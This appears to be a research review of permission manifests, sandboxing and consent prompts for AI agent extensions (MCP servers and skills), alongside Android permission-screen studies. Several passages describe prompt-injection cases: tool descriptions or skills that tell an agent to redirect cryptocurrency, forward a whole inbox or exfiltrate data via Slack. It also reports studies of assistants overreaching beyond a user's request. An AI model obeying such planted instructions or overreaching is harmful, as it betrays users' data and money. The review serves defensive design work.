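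Metere lists revocation during a session as an open problem. The paper argues that a host should remove a revoked signer's skills at the next action that needs a permission check, instead of letting them finish. This is difficult in the scheme because the host locks its list of trusted keys at startup, which stops an attacker from adding a key during a task but also stops the host from removing a revoked one. A separate list of revoked keys, which the host could extend but never shorten, would avoid the conflict.

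Users also need to be able to withdraw their consent. Michael and Roesner found that reopened sessions in Claude Cowork kept access that users had no way to remove. The host can use the consent record to enforce a withdrawal. When the translator deletes the record for Receipt Filer, the extension's next action should fail.

A change of owner can defeat all of these checks. mise records each project's signer and blocks a different one until a person approves it. It identifies a GitHub project by a number that stays the same when the project is renamed or moves to another account. If someone deletes a project and another person creates one with the same name, the number differs and mise blocks the new project. But if the owner transfers the project to someone else, updates still install after a single warning about the new name. The documentation justifies this on the grounds that only the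 current owner can make the transfer, and users already trust that owner to sign releases.

This reasoning works against theft, but it's much less convincing when a developer sells an extension. The developer of The Great Suspender, a Chrome extension with about two million users, sold it in 2020 to a buyer who wasn't publicly identified. Google removed it in February 2021 because it contained malware. Its users had granted access to the original developer, and the buyer acquired that access along with the code.

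If Receipt Filer's publisher sold the business together with its signing key, the buyer's first update would have the same key, the same name and a higher version number, so no signature check could detect the sale. A store could require publishers to report a change of ownership and hold back updates until they do. The host could then show the translator a prompt to allow or refuse the new owner access to her receipts. If a dishonest seller didn't report the sale, only enforcement would limit what the buyer could take.

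## Does the extension do only what its manifest says?

A manifest limits an extension only if the host enforces it. If the host only displays "may send data to books.example", Receipt Filer can still send data anywhere, and the translator is relying on its publisher, or on whoever has since bought the business. If the host blocks every other address, Receipt Filer can send data only to books.example, even if its publisher is dishonest.

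Enforcement also changes the mistakes publishers make. Pandey and colleagues note that earlier studies of Android apps, browser extensions and Alexa skills all found developers requesting more permissions than they needed. On those platforms, leaving out a needed permission broke the product, while requesting an unnecessary one did the developer little harm. The allowed-tools field in agent skills doesn't block anything, and the more common mistake there is to leave out abilities the skill uses. If hosts start to enforce manifests, publishers will probably leave out fewer abilities and request more that they don't need.

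### How a host enforces a list

The basic rule is that an extension starts with no access, the host adds what the user has granted, and everything else fails. The host can enforce this rule at different points, but each one misses some of what an extension does.

A sandbox around the extension's program blocks access to files and websites outside its permissions, whatever the code does. This is the strongest option for an MCP server that runs on the user's machine.

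*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an MCP proxy that sits between the agent and a tool server and checks each call before forwarding it. The proxy receives the tool's name and the inputs the agent sends, but no central authority verifies that a tool does only what its description states. The proxy also uses a language model to classify tools before it applies the rules, so the rules may not stop a dangerous tool that the model labels harmless.

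The host can also check the agent's actions just before it carries them out. Skills need this check because a skill often has no program of its own to confine. But the check may cover only a command such as "run this script", not what the script will do.

For Receipt Filer, a host could combine these methods. A sandbox would expose one laptop folder, the host's mail connection would return messages from one mail folder, and a network filter would allow one site.

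Training the model to limit the access it uses is a weaker alternative. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to use no more access than its task required. They conclude that this training is a useful extra layer but doesn't replace permission checks and sandboxes.

### Containers for MCP servers

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026; first released as a preprint in October 2025) adapts Android's permission model to MCP servers. Each server has a manifest with a short description and a list of capabilities, which the publisher picks from a fixed vocabulary of 18. The vocabulary covers files, the operating system, the network, devices such as cameras, and a few others such as location and the clipboard. To build it, the researchers matched 16 uses of agents from published papers to Android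 permissions, dropped or merged those that made sense only on a phone, and added some for desktop computers.

The manifest's entries are deliberately general. A file server's manifest lists reading and writing files but not which files. When the server first runs, the user specifies the details, such as a particular folder, whether access is read-only, or an exact web address. If the agent requests a kind of access that the manifest doesn't list, the system stops the server. If a limit never changes, the publisher can set it in advance. This arrangement would suit Receipt Filer, because its publisher knows the accounting site's address but only the translator knows where she keeps her receipts.

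AgentBound runs each server in a Docker container, an isolated environment that starts with no privileges. It makes only the approved folders visible inside the container and passes in only the approved environment variables. It also looks up the IP address of each approved site and uses a firewall to block all other traffic. The servers need no changes. The researchers found that the container added up to about 400 milliseconds to a server's startup and less than a millisecond to each operation afterwards.

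AgentBound downloads and installs the server inside the container before it turns on the firewall, so code that runs during installation could apparently contact any site. Several websites can also share one numerical address, so allowing one may allow the others. The prototype covers files, environment variables and the network. Access to a camera or microphone would be all or nothing, and finer control over devices, location or the clipboard would need a separate trusted program.

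In tests with malicious servers, AgentBound stopped all nine attacks that tried to access system resources outside the granted permissions. In one, a maps server quietly replaced Google's address with an attacker's, and the firewall blocked it. But the total excludes attacks that stay within the permissions or work only on the model, which the researchers say access control can't stop.

### Manifests written by a model

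Existing servers have no such manifests, so Bühler and colleagues generated them for 296 popular ones. A small model read each server's code and documentation and drafted a manifest five times, and a larger model merged the drafts. To check the results, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 of the servers. The generated manifests matched theirs on 787 of 816 entries (17 capabilities for each server) and were identical for 28 of the 48 servers.

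The second figure is more useful to someone installing a server. Four capabilities dominate the generated manifests: using the network, reading environment variables, reading files and writing files. Together they account for about three entries per server, so most of the 816 entries are probably blanks, on which agreement is easy. The translator would be installing one server, and 20 of the 48 generated manifests in this sample differed from the human one, usually by a single entry. Of the 29 differences, 23 were capabilities the model had left out and six were ones it had added.

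The researchers also sent 96 generated manifests to the servers' maintainers. Seventeen accepted theirs as correct, four rejected them, four were still discussing them, and 71 did not reply. The 80.9% accuracy that the paper reports for this review therefore appears to be based only on the 21 manifests that maintainers accepted or rejected.

If a manifest omits a permission the extension uses, the prompt is false on a host that doesn't enforce the manifest, and the extension breaks on a host that does. Suppose a generated manifest for Receipt Filer omits permission to save files, and the host blocks the extension from saving them. If the translator switches enforcement off because that is the easiest fix, she will have less protection than a complete manifest would have given her.

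An unneeded permission in the manifest causes no visible fault. The extension works and the prompt correctly lists what the host will allow, but the translator has granted access that the extension doesn't need and that an attacker could later use. She might also refuse a good tool because of the extra permission. One maintainer found such a permission, to read files, in the manifest of a server that only contacted online services.

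Generating manifests also makes consent depend on a language model again. Even if the host's fixed software turned every entry into an accurate sentence, the entries would be a model's interpretation of material the publisher wrote. A publisher could write a code comment saying that the server needs to run commands, and the model might add that permission to the manifest. AgentBound rejects entries outside its vocabulary, but that check would not catch this one because "run commands" is in the vocabulary. Enforcement makes omitted permissions fairly harmless to security, so the main risk is that the model adds permissions the server doesn't need.

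Bühler and colleagues intend for developers to review the drafts, and a publisher who signs a reviewed manifest at least takes responsibility for it. But three quarters of the maintainers they contacted didn't answer, so for many existing servers a store or the host's maker would have to review the drafts.

A safer arrangement lets a model narrow permissions but never widen them. In *RuntimeTickets* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026), a model proposes limits for each task, and ordinary software rejects any proposal that exceeds what the host has already granted. If a malicious skill misleads the model, at worst the existing grant is not narrowed or the task fails.

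### Permissions for skills

SkillGuard, which Pan and colleagues published in June 2026, checks an agent's tool calls while it follows a skill. It sorts permissions into eight groups: storage, code repositories, the network, running programs, hardware, system settings, secrets, and the agent's own tools and helper agents. Each permission also has a protection level. Fetching a web page is "normal", posting data to one is "dangerous", using the camera is "system", and some access to secrets is "redact". These levels are separate from the allow, confirm or deny setting on each manifest entry.

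The levels would make poor warnings by themselves. Pan and colleagues classified about three quarters of the permissions that marketplace skills needed as "dangerous" or "system". A screen that marks most of its lines as dangerous does little to help the user choose between two extensions.

In 1,260 marketplace skills, the researchers found 1,408 mentions of something an agent would act on, such as a file or a web page, and SkillGuard's vocabulary had a category for all but one (99.93%). The count covers only explicit instructions. It suggests that publishers would rarely lack a word for what those instructions request, but not that they would choose the right words or that the text mentions everything a bundled script touches.

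Scripts and shell commands are the hardest to check, because one command can read a file, install a package and contact a website. When a skill wants to run a command, SkillGuard has a second model read the command and any script it refers to, then infer which permissions the command needs. This is how it caught the file_backup.py script described earlier. SkillGuard blocks the command if the analysis fails, but an undeclared action may still run if the analysis is wrong. A sandbox would stop that action without anyone having to predict it.

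The paper gives two accounts of what happens when a skill needs a permission missing from its manifest. In one passage SkillGuard asks the user, and in another it blocks the action, as it did in the tests. This difference matters for installation prompts because, if a runtime prompt can add permissions, the list on the installation screen no longer shows everything the skill could be allowed to do. The translator might then approve, while busy, something she would have refused at installation.

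SkillGuard cut the success rate of attacks that blended in with a skill's normal work from 35.3% to 20.7%, and that of blunter attacks from 36.7% to 18.0%. Overall, the number of successful attacks fell by less than half, from 108 of 300 to 58, at least when every declared permission was approved automatically.

SkillGuard also interfered with ordinary work. Agents completed the legitimate task in 87.1% of 124 runs without it and 80.6% with it. All eight lost tasks were on one agent, Codex CLI, where the researchers suspect that the manifests lacked permissions the work needed. Two people had written those manifests carefully and could test the skills, so manifests from hurried publishers would presumably block more legitimate tasks. These runs used skills that contained the blended attacks, so clean skills might fare differently. With SkillGuard, agents also used an average of 24.7% more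 tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. Its effect on running time was mixed, partly because some agents gave up quickly when blocked and others kept trying.

### When a skill misuses permissions the agent already has

Pan and colleagues found that many of the attacks that got past SkillGuard had needed no extra permission. One skill for handling email included an instruction to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address "for monitoring". Its manifest already allowed it to send email because that was part of its job. Another skill, for editing Word documents, included an instruction to replace politically sensitive words, which needed only the read and write access that any edit requires.

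Phone permissions mostly limit what an app's own code can do. A skill's text can also lead an agent to use access that the agent already has for other reasons. Computer scientists call a program in this position a "confused deputy" because someone else tricks it into using its legitimate access for them.

An extension with almost no permissions of its own can still cause harm by manipulating the agent into misusing other tools. One server in the AgentBound tests provided the time, but its tool description also contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to another address. Confining the time server could not prevent this, because the agent made the transfers through a different server and the time server itself did nothing unusual. An installation prompt stating that the time server could do little except report the time would have been short and true, but badly misleading.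 *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that an attacker who manipulates the agent gains the combined abilities of all its loaded tools. The risk of adding an extension therefore depends partly on what the user has already installed.

The misleading text can also come from someone other than the publisher, since anyone can email the translator a fake receipt containing instructions for her agent. Pandey and colleagues found 628 skills, about a tenth of their sample, that combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Receipt Filer has all three. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) demonstrates a slower version of this attack, in which an instruction hidden in a GitHub issue (a comment thread about a software project) returned to the agent's context through its stored conversation history. The agent had permission to read that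 history and to send Slack messages. The paper points out that the user had not, by granting either permission, authorised the agent to send the information to a recipient named by the hidden instruction.

SkillGuard separates context from action. Context covers what a skill puts in front of the model, such as instructions, examples, retrieved documents and stored memories. Action covers what the agent then does with files, websites and other tools. The separation makes loading outside content a permission of its own, which a manifest can declare and a prompt can mention. It also means the checks on actions don't depend on the model recognising a trick.

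But SkillGuard enforces both kinds of permission when the agent calls a tool. It can control whether a skill loads a document, but not how the document then influences the model. Once the document is loaded, only the checks on actions remain, and the email and Word attacks passed those. SkillGuard also keeps one policy for the whole session, built from the host's defaults, the manifests of loaded skills and the user's approvals. As described, this seems to let one skill's instructions use permissions that another skill declared.

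A host could tighten this by applying Receipt Filer's permissions to the whole agent while it files receipts. The agent then couldn't open the translator's calendar during that job, whatever instructions the skill or a fake receipt contained. Deciding when the job ends is difficult, because their text stays in the model's context afterwards and may still influence the next task. Starting each extension's work in a fresh context would help, but the agent couldn't use what it learned in one job to do another.

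### Which limits make a permission informative

"Run commands" and "access the network" accurately describe many extensions, including ransomware, so the translator learns almost nothing about Receipt Filer from them. Permissions this broad are common for online accounts too. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that connects to GitHub with an older type of access token. A single permission on that token, "repo", gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. *MCP-38* lists similar cases, such as a file tool that can access the whole home directory when it needs only one project folder, and an email summariser that can also delete and send messages.

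Adding a limit makes such a permission more informative, but the host can enforce only limits on things it can observe.

| Limit | Without it | With it | What can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | Can save files | Can save files in Documents/Receipts | A sandbox that exposes only that folder |
| Domain | Can access the network | Can send data to books.example | A firewall or network proxy |
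| Recipient | Can send data to books.example | Can add entries to your own account at books.example | Software that reads each request, or a host that holds the login itself |
| Amount | Can make payments | Can pay up to €20 a month | A counter that the host keeps between sessions |

Path and domain limits are the easiest to enforce because operating systems and networks already work with folders and addresses. They would have stopped many of the simpler attacks described above. Pan and colleagues recommend adding domain limits to SkillGuard for this reason.

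A domain limit isn't always enough to prevent data theft. An attacker could open an account at the translator's accounting site and have the agent send her receipts to that account. The site's address would be on the approved list, so a firewall would let them through. Gao and colleagues tested attacks that send stolen data to a destination the user has already permitted. Before each task, their system fixes the recipient, the kind of item the agent should deliver and the total amount it may send. A gateway without a language model then checks every outgoing message against those limits.

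Across all their main tests with malicious skills, attacks succeeded in 27.5% of runs without protection. A fixed list of approved destinations, modelled on AgentBound's, reduced this to 15.8%, and the per-task limits reduced it to zero. SkillGuard, which they tested only on Claude Code, also let through messages to permitted recipients. It checked the kind of command but not the destination.

The perfect score calls for some caution because Gao and colleagues built both the system and the simulated services they tested it on, and they gave the host the correct recipient, format and amount for every task. In daily use, somebody has to supply those facts. The legitimate deliveries were also unencrypted, so the gateway could read them. Most real services encrypt their traffic, so a host would need to see the content before encryption to check it the same way. Still, the result shows convincingly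 that a check on recipient, content and amount can catch attacks that a list of destinations misses.

An installation screen can't show limits for each task, because the user hasn't requested a task yet. *SkillScope* (2026) judges whether each action is both permitted and necessary for the user's latest request, which it can't do until the user makes one. At installation, the translator can agree only to standing limits, for example that Receipt Filer may add entries to her account at one site. A later task can narrow that permission to the fourteen receipts she wants filed that day.

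Some limits that users would like, such as "only for bookkeeping", are impossible to enforce because no firewall or sandbox can detect what data is used for. If the publisher wants to make that promise, the host should show it as the publisher's claim, outside the permission list. "Only amounts and dates" is easier to enforce, because the host could require Receipt Filer to send a form with those two fields and reject anything else.

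Narrow permissions also have drawbacks. Each extra limit is another detail the publisher can get wrong, and a wrong limit stops the extension from working. In AgentBound, users must consent again on each run if the folders keep changing. This would hardly affect Receipt Filer, which does the same job in the same places every week. An extension for general programming may need new folders, packages and websites every day. Its publisher can't list them in advance, so an accurate prompt has to be broad.

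## What do people do with permission requests from apps, browser extensions and online accounts?

For several years, Android phones listed an app's permissions before every installation. The operating system supplied the wording and blocked anything the app hadn't requested. The prompt proposed for Receipt Filer is similar in both respects, so research on the Android screen is a fair guide to how an accurate, enforced list might work for the translator.

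### Android's installation screen

The best-known evidence comes from *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012). At the time, users of Google's app store first saw a page with an app's description, screenshots and reviews. After they pressed "Download", a second page showed the permissions, and they could only accept all of them or cancel.

In September 2011 the researchers surveyed 308 Android users recruited through in-app advertisements. A month later they met 25 people in a coffee shop in the San Francisco Bay Area and watched them install apps on their own phones. These participants thought the study was about how people choose and use apps. They were asked to find a coupon app and think aloud as they did so. After each participant passed the permissions page, the researchers asked what had been on it.

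Four of 24 participants (17%) had looked at the permissions. Ten hadn't looked but knew that the page listed them, and the other ten didn't know the list existed. In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at permissions the last time they downloaded an app. Twenty-four people are too few for a precise estimate (the 95% confidence interval is 5% to 37%), and people often exaggerate how careful they are, but the similar results from observation and self-report support each other.

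The researchers also tested whether people understood the list. Each of 302 survey respondents answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allowed. An answer counted as correct only if it included every right option and no wrong ones. Only eight people (2.6%) got all three questions right. Across all answers, 21% were correct and 53% contained at least one right option. Narrow permissions were easier to understand. Nearly half of those asked about "Read calendar events" got it exactly right, compared with 11% for "Full Internet access".

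Many of the mistakes seemed to come from Android's category headings, which appeared in larger type than the specific permissions below them. The permissions were described accurately, but the headings suggested something broader. For example, "Directly call phone numbers" appeared under "Services that cost you money". Thirty people correctly answered that this permission let an app place calls, and 27 thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card.

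In the coffee shop, participants explained the permissions of an app they already used, and on average 39% of their descriptions were correct. The researchers then asked whether that app could send text messages without the participant's knowledge. Nine of the 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. Most of the apps did not have permission to send texts, but eleven people believed theirs could anyway, often because it had internet access or a permission under "Phone calls". One of the eleven, who had some experience writing Android apps, didn't know whether texting needed its own permission.

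Receipt Filer's list has the same weakness. Its three accurate lines don't tell the translator that opening a command line would require a fourth.

The list did affect some decisions. In the survey, 57% of respondents said they had decided against an app because of its permissions. Felt and colleagues warn that this figure may be inflated, since the "yes" answers came first and the question followed a quiz about permissions. Of the 25 participants questioned in person, five (20%) could describe a specific time they had done this. One had rejected a social networking app because it might post her exact location. Two of the five had scored very poorly on comprehension, so people sometimes act on permissions they don't understand.

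### Why so few people read the list

One common explanation is habituation, where people stop paying attention to a message they have seen too often. Of the ten participants who knew about the list but ignored it, three volunteered that they used to read it. Another participant had once worried about location access, but lost her concern as one app after another requested it. About 90% of apps triggered a permission warning at the time, so people had many chances to get used to them. However, this evidence comes from a few people's memories of their own behaviour.

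In *Trained to accept?*, a field experiment published in 2010, Böhme and Köpsell tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite requests and button labels that indicated a voluntary decision made people less likely to consent. People were more likely to accept when the dialog looked like an end-user licence agreement, the long legal text that software displays during installation. They conclude that years of compulsory agreements have trained people to accept without thinking.

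The experiment measured the effect of a dialog's wording and appearance. The researchers had no control over what participants had clicked through in the past, so the idea that past dialogs had trained them is an inference. Two participants in the study by Felt and colleagues gave accounts that fit it. They had never noticed the permission list, but they knew they were agreeing to something on that page, which they took for legal terms and had never read. A later experiment on cookie banners gives more direct evidence, because the design of earlier banners changed how people answered neutral ones shortly afterwards.

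Another explanation is that the list came too late, after the user had compared several apps, chosen one and pressed "Download". Kelley, Cranor and Sadeh (2013), in *Privacy as Part of the App Decision-Making Process*, tested this by showing the information earlier. They designed a "Privacy Facts" checklist of the types of information an app used, and put it on the first page, between the description and the reviews. They tried it with 20 people in a laboratory, then ran an online experiment with 366.

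Participants in the online experiment role-played choosing between two apps in each of six categories. One app in each pair requested fewer permissions. Some participants saw Android's usual list in its usual place, some saw that list moved to the first page, and others saw the checklist. The table shows the percentage who chose the app with fewer permissions.

| Category | Usual Android list | Same list on the first page | Privacy Facts checklist |
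|---|---|---|---|
| Word game | 41% | 50% | 61% |
| Calorie tracking | 56% | 73% | 73% |
| Twitter | 25% | 35% | 53% |
| Document scanning | 73% | 63% | 60% |
| Streaming music | 18% | 23% | 29% |
| Flight tracking | 41% | 37% | 35% |

Moving the list helped in the first three categories. The move accounted for all of the checklist's advantage in calorie tracking, about half in word games and about a third for Twitter apps. The checklist's clearer format and wording presumably account for the rest.

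The results for the other categories are less encouraging. One of the two music apps was from a well-known brand, and the flight trackers had different star ratings. Kelley and colleagues conclude that brand and rating can outweigh or cancel the effect of privacy information. That doesn't explain the result for document scanning, where the checklist did worse than the usual list. One participant said the checklist influenced her choice only when it seemed to be "the only thing to distinguish between the two apps". Others said they cared more about ratings and usefulness.

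Role-playing also made the choice less realistic, because participants didn't have to keep the app afterwards. But even in an experiment, where people tend to be more careful than usual, they looked at Android's permissions display for an average of only 3.19 seconds.

If Receipt Filer is the only receipt tool that works with the translator's accounting site, a clear list of its permissions can still help her decide whether to install it, but she can't use the list to choose a tool that needs less access.

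The all-or-nothing choice probably discouraged reading too, because people had little reason to study eight permissions if they could refuse one only by giving up the app. This is an inference for phones, since none of these experiments compared the same installation screen with and without separate switches. Cookie notices provide a partial test. In an experiment in *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), more than 36,000 visitors to a German shopping site saw notices that differed in the number of choices and in whether options were preselected. Visitors accepted tracking more often when they had a single yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately.

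Ticking several boxes takes more effort than clicking one button, so this doesn't prove that separate choices are better informed. Felt and colleagues opposed adding separate switches to Android until people understood permissions better. Even their best participants made mistakes, and the researchers thought switches would complicate the screen without giving users more real control.

Finally, Android's wording mostly named a resource but not what an app might do with it. For example, "Read phone state and identity" doesn't tell users that an app could track them across apps. One participant knew what such phrases meant "in terms of the face value of the words" but not what they meant for his phone.

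Felt and colleagues measured the misunderstanding, but not how much better people would choose if the screen described consequences. However, in *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) cite work showing that more privacy information and personal examples help people choose apps with fewer permissions. A personal example might name a message from the translator's own receipts folder that Receipt Filer could read.

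### From installation screens to runtime requests

iPhones already asked for access to a few kinds of data, such as location or photos, when an app first needed them. Shortly before Android adopted this approach in 2015, Wijesekera and colleagues investigated what people would have refused if Android had let them.

The researchers lent modified phones to 36 people, who used them for a week in place of their own. The recruitment advertisement did not mention privacy or security. The phones recorded each time an app used a protected resource, and occasionally took a screenshot when an app used one of twelve permissions that earlier researchers had singled out for runtime requests. One screenshot shows a participant's Solitaire game while Spotify, running in the background, scanned for nearby Wi-Fi networks. At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants some of these screenshots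 and asked whether they had expected the access and whether they would have blocked it.

At least 80% of participants would have blocked at least one request, and overall they wanted to block more than a third of the requests they saw. Their answers depended on how much they cared about that kind of data and whether they understood why the app needed it. The researchers connect this to Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, in which a privacy violation occurs when someone's information is used in a way that goes against their expectations. For example, you'd expect a map app to read your location at a junction, but you wouldn't expect a card game to do so.

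These people had all accepted the same permissions at installation, or at least clicked past them, so acceptance on an installation screen is poor evidence that users are comfortable with everything on it. But the study probably overstates how much they would refuse in practice, because blocking a permission on a real phone may stop the app from working, and saying "I would have blocked that" in an interview has no such risk.

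Refusal rates were indeed lower once people had a real choice. In a six-week study of 157 people whose phones used runtime requests, participants accepted 84% of the requests they received. Women refused about twice as often as men. A larger study followed people on their own phones for 30 days and found that they were more than twice as likely to refuse an unexpected request as an expected one, even after allowing for other factors. The theory of contextual integrity would predict this result, and this time the decisions had consequences.

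A refusal rate of 16% doesn't show that runtime requests work better than installation screens, because refusing a runtime request has different consequences from refusing at installation. Someone who denies a game access to her contacts on a recent Android phone can still play it, whereas in 2011 she had to give up the game. The studies also used different people and versions of Android, and a count of refused requests can't be compared with a count of people who remember cancelling an installation.

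Runtime requests have a clear advantage because the user can see what she was doing when the request appeared. If she has just pressed a camera button, a request for the camera makes sense. An installation screen can't provide this context because she hasn't used the app yet. But as Felt and colleagues point out, Android's designers had chosen to ask at installation partly because they feared that repeated prompts would teach people to say "OK" to everything. Many studies support that fear, but the installation screen did little better.

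Context may also matter less than the text on the screen. *Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021) compared the effects of a developer's explanation and the timing of the request. In *The Power of Words*, discussed below, the same researchers report that the explanation mattered more.

Runtime requests did not solve the problem of comprehension either. Android now asks about groups of related permissions, such as everything to do with contacts or phone calls. When researchers surveyed 1,559 Android users in 2021, only 6.1% could accurately infer what a group covered from the information the system provided. This result doesn't show whether comprehension has improved or declined since 2012, because the questions were different. It suggests that a familiar group name can be as uninformative as a vague heading on the old installation screen.

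### Does a stated reason change the answer?

Kelley and colleagues noticed that participants asked why apps needed permissions, but made up a reason themselves when someone asked them why an app might need a certain one. If the screen didn't tell the translator why Receipt Filer needed to read her whole mailbox, she could probably think of a reason herself.

Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel (2025), in *The Power of Words*, cite earlier research in which almost any explanation from a developer, even a meaningless one, tended to raise approval. The 30-day study of Android users is consistent with this, as people refused requests with an explanation about half as often as requests without one. But the explanations may not account for the whole difference, because developers chose which requests to explain, and those who write explanations may also make better apps or request permissions at more sensible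 moments. The researchers adjusted for other factors, but this can't fully replace random assignment.

Elbitar and colleagues used random assignment to test how the wording of an explanation affects whether people grant a permission. They first examined 720 sentences that real Android apps used to justify a permission. Of these, 58% named a specific feature, 12% were vague and 30% gave no purpose. They then built 320 explanations from common phrases and showed each of 960 people four, each for a different permission. Participants imagined that each explanation came from a newly installed app and chose whether to allow or deny the permission.

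The plainest explanation said only that the app couldn't work correctly without the permission. According to the researchers' statistical model, a typical participant who saw it would grant the permission about 64% of the time. Adding "We do not collect or transfer any personal data outside your phone" would raise approval to about 72%, and a reminder that users can change permissions later would raise it to about 69%. Polite wording from the app, "We would like", would reduce approval to about 56%, perhaps because it made the permission sound optional. Böhme and Köpsell found an effect in the same direction in a very different setting.

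Naming a specific purpose, such as scanning documents, made people feel better informed and more satisfied but didn't significantly change how often they approved requests. A pointer to the privacy policy on the developer's website also made people feel better informed, although it contained no useful information. The researchers call this finding "somewhat worrisome" and suggest that users may assume somebody has checked these statements.

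The promise about personal data had the largest effect on approval, though participants could not verify it. This partly supports the earlier worry about reassurance in installation prompts. If Receipt Filer's publisher wrote "We never keep your mail", more people would probably accept, regardless of what the company did with the messages. Users also can't rely on developers to be accurate. Other researchers found that developers claimed in many runtime explanations that an app needed only basic permissions when it requested more, and that most developers described the benefits to the user but not how they would use the data.

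However, the newest experiment found no such effect on decisions. In *When Android Apps Request Location with a Reason*, Smith and Jain (2027) randomly assigned 2,579 Android users in the United States to location requests with or without reasons. They also varied the reasons, some of which said that the app would use the data to make money. They did not find that the presence or content of a reason changed whether people granted access, but the type of app and the user's demographics mattered. Reasons that didn't involve advertising could improve people's opinion of Android.

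The two experiments are compatible despite their apparent differences, since neither found that a specific purpose made much difference to approval. The effects Elbitar and colleagues found came from extra promises and tone rather than from the reason. Smith and Jain tested only location, which many people have been asked for so often that they may already have a settled view. Both experiments measured approval, so they do not show whether a stated reason helps people separate good requests from bad ones. Participants in both were also responding to requests in an experiment, so neither shows what people do with apps they depend on.

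Smith and Jain also surveyed 323 developers, most of whom supported a rule that apps must give a reason for location access. Many expected more users to grant access as a result. Developers also worried that some apps would give dishonest reasons and asked how the platform would verify them.

### Online accounts and browser extensions

People who connect an outside service to an online account see a similar list of permissions, and they must also work out who is asking for them. Felt and colleagues describe a study by King and others of Facebook applications, which showed a permission dialog before they could read a user's data. The study itself ran as a Facebook application, so participants had been shown this dialog when they entered, but only a minority said they had noticed it.

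Participants knew that a privacy researcher had made this application, so they may have been less wary than usual. Only about half of them correctly answered each basic question about the platform, such as whether Facebook creates the applications on it. Someone who thinks Facebook made an application will think the request comes from a company that already has her data. The same misunderstanding helped the "Google Docs" attacker in 2017.

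Chrome's permission prompt for browser extensions is closer to the old Android screen. It appears after the user clicks "Add to Chrome", and the user must accept the whole list of permissions or cancel. The findings about late, all-or-nothing lists therefore probably apply to Chrome's prompt, although this is an inference from its design. The same problem would arise with an agent's skills or plugins if the host showed permissions only after the user had chosen one.

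### Do people ignore permissions?

Most people in this research ignored the permissions on Android's installation screen, but some didn't, and ignoring permissions doesn't necessarily mean that people don't care about them.

Felt and colleagues used a standard questionnaire to identify the respondents most concerned about privacy. Even in that group, only 40.5% said they had looked at permissions during their last installation. The figure for everyone else was 13.9%. In a more recent survey of 309 Android and iPhone users, *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (Tahaei, Abu-Salma and Rashid, 2023), most regarded granting permissions as their own responsibility. Some of Kelley and colleagues' participants instead assumed that Google was protecting them.

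People also learned about permissions from reviews and news articles. In Felt and colleagues' survey, 71% of respondents said they had read a review before their last installation, about four times as many as had looked at permissions. Six of the 25 people in the coffee shop had learned from reviews or news articles what a permission meant or why an app wanted it. One of them had never noticed that the installation page contained the same information. Felt and colleagues suggest that a minority of careful users could protect everyone else by writing about suspicious requests. Five of the 25 both paid attention to permissions at least sometimes and understood them reasonably well. But such warnings only help with extensions that have enough users to attract reviews, and Receipt Filer may have few.

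The experiments also show that the same kind of information can influence people more when they see it earlier or in clearer terms, and the field studies show that people refuse unexpected requests more often. These results would be hard to explain if people didn't care about permissions. But the effects are limited. In Kelley and colleagues' most successful category, about a quarter of participants still chose the app that requested more permissions. It is safest to expect that most people will spend a few seconds on an installation prompt, some will misread it and a minority will change their minds because of it.

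It is unclear how well these findings apply to the translator. The most detailed evidence on installation screens dates from 2011, when Android defined 134 permissions, and that version of the screen no longer exists. Most of its comprehension data came from people who answered an advertisement in return for a free song. Since 2011, users have answered many more permission requests, which may have made them more knowledgeable or more tired of being asked. The recent experiments have larger samples, but they concern runtime requests for familiar things such as cameras and location, and none asked people to judge a request like Receipt Filer's.

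## What do people do when the request comes from an AI agent?

Searches of recent preprints found no controlled experiments on installation prompts for agent extensions, though they did not cover the wider web. Existing experiments test runtime prompts or standing rules that users set for an agent's later actions, so their results apply to installation only by inference. For example, in a study of 16 people, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) compared two consent interfaces for individual calls to MCP tools.

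The closest thing to an installation study is a class exercise in which students judged agent skills before approving them. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* reports that seven of the 11 respondents said beforehand that skills can do more than scripts, but mostly in general terms. Afterwards, six gave more specific answers about checking how the agent behaves as well as how the code runs. One student admitted missing that the setting "persistence=true" would keep the agent running in the background. A fixed sentence explaining the setting in plain language might have helped. The exercise had 11 respondents, a teacher and no comparison group, so it can't show what the translator would do alone with a prompt.

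### Rules set in advance

A standing rule resembles a permission granted at installation, because in both cases the user decides before knowing exactly what the agent will do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, published in August 2026, Ting Yan compared such rules with two other designs. The 113 participants lived in the United States, and none worked in the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a scripted day of emails, an airport trip and evening chores.

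The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had requested, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the request, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with budgeting.

In one design, 34 people approved or refused every action. In another, a language model reviewed each action first and allowed eight, and 44 people decided the other ten. In the third, 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically. Yan fixed the category of every action beforehand, so mistakes by a tool classifier could not affect the results.

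The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, about 40%, compared with 59.6% for those who had to approve each action and 53.9% for those with model review. After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first gap remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added 19 people to the rules group after the initial random assignment, but both gaps were slightly larger without them.

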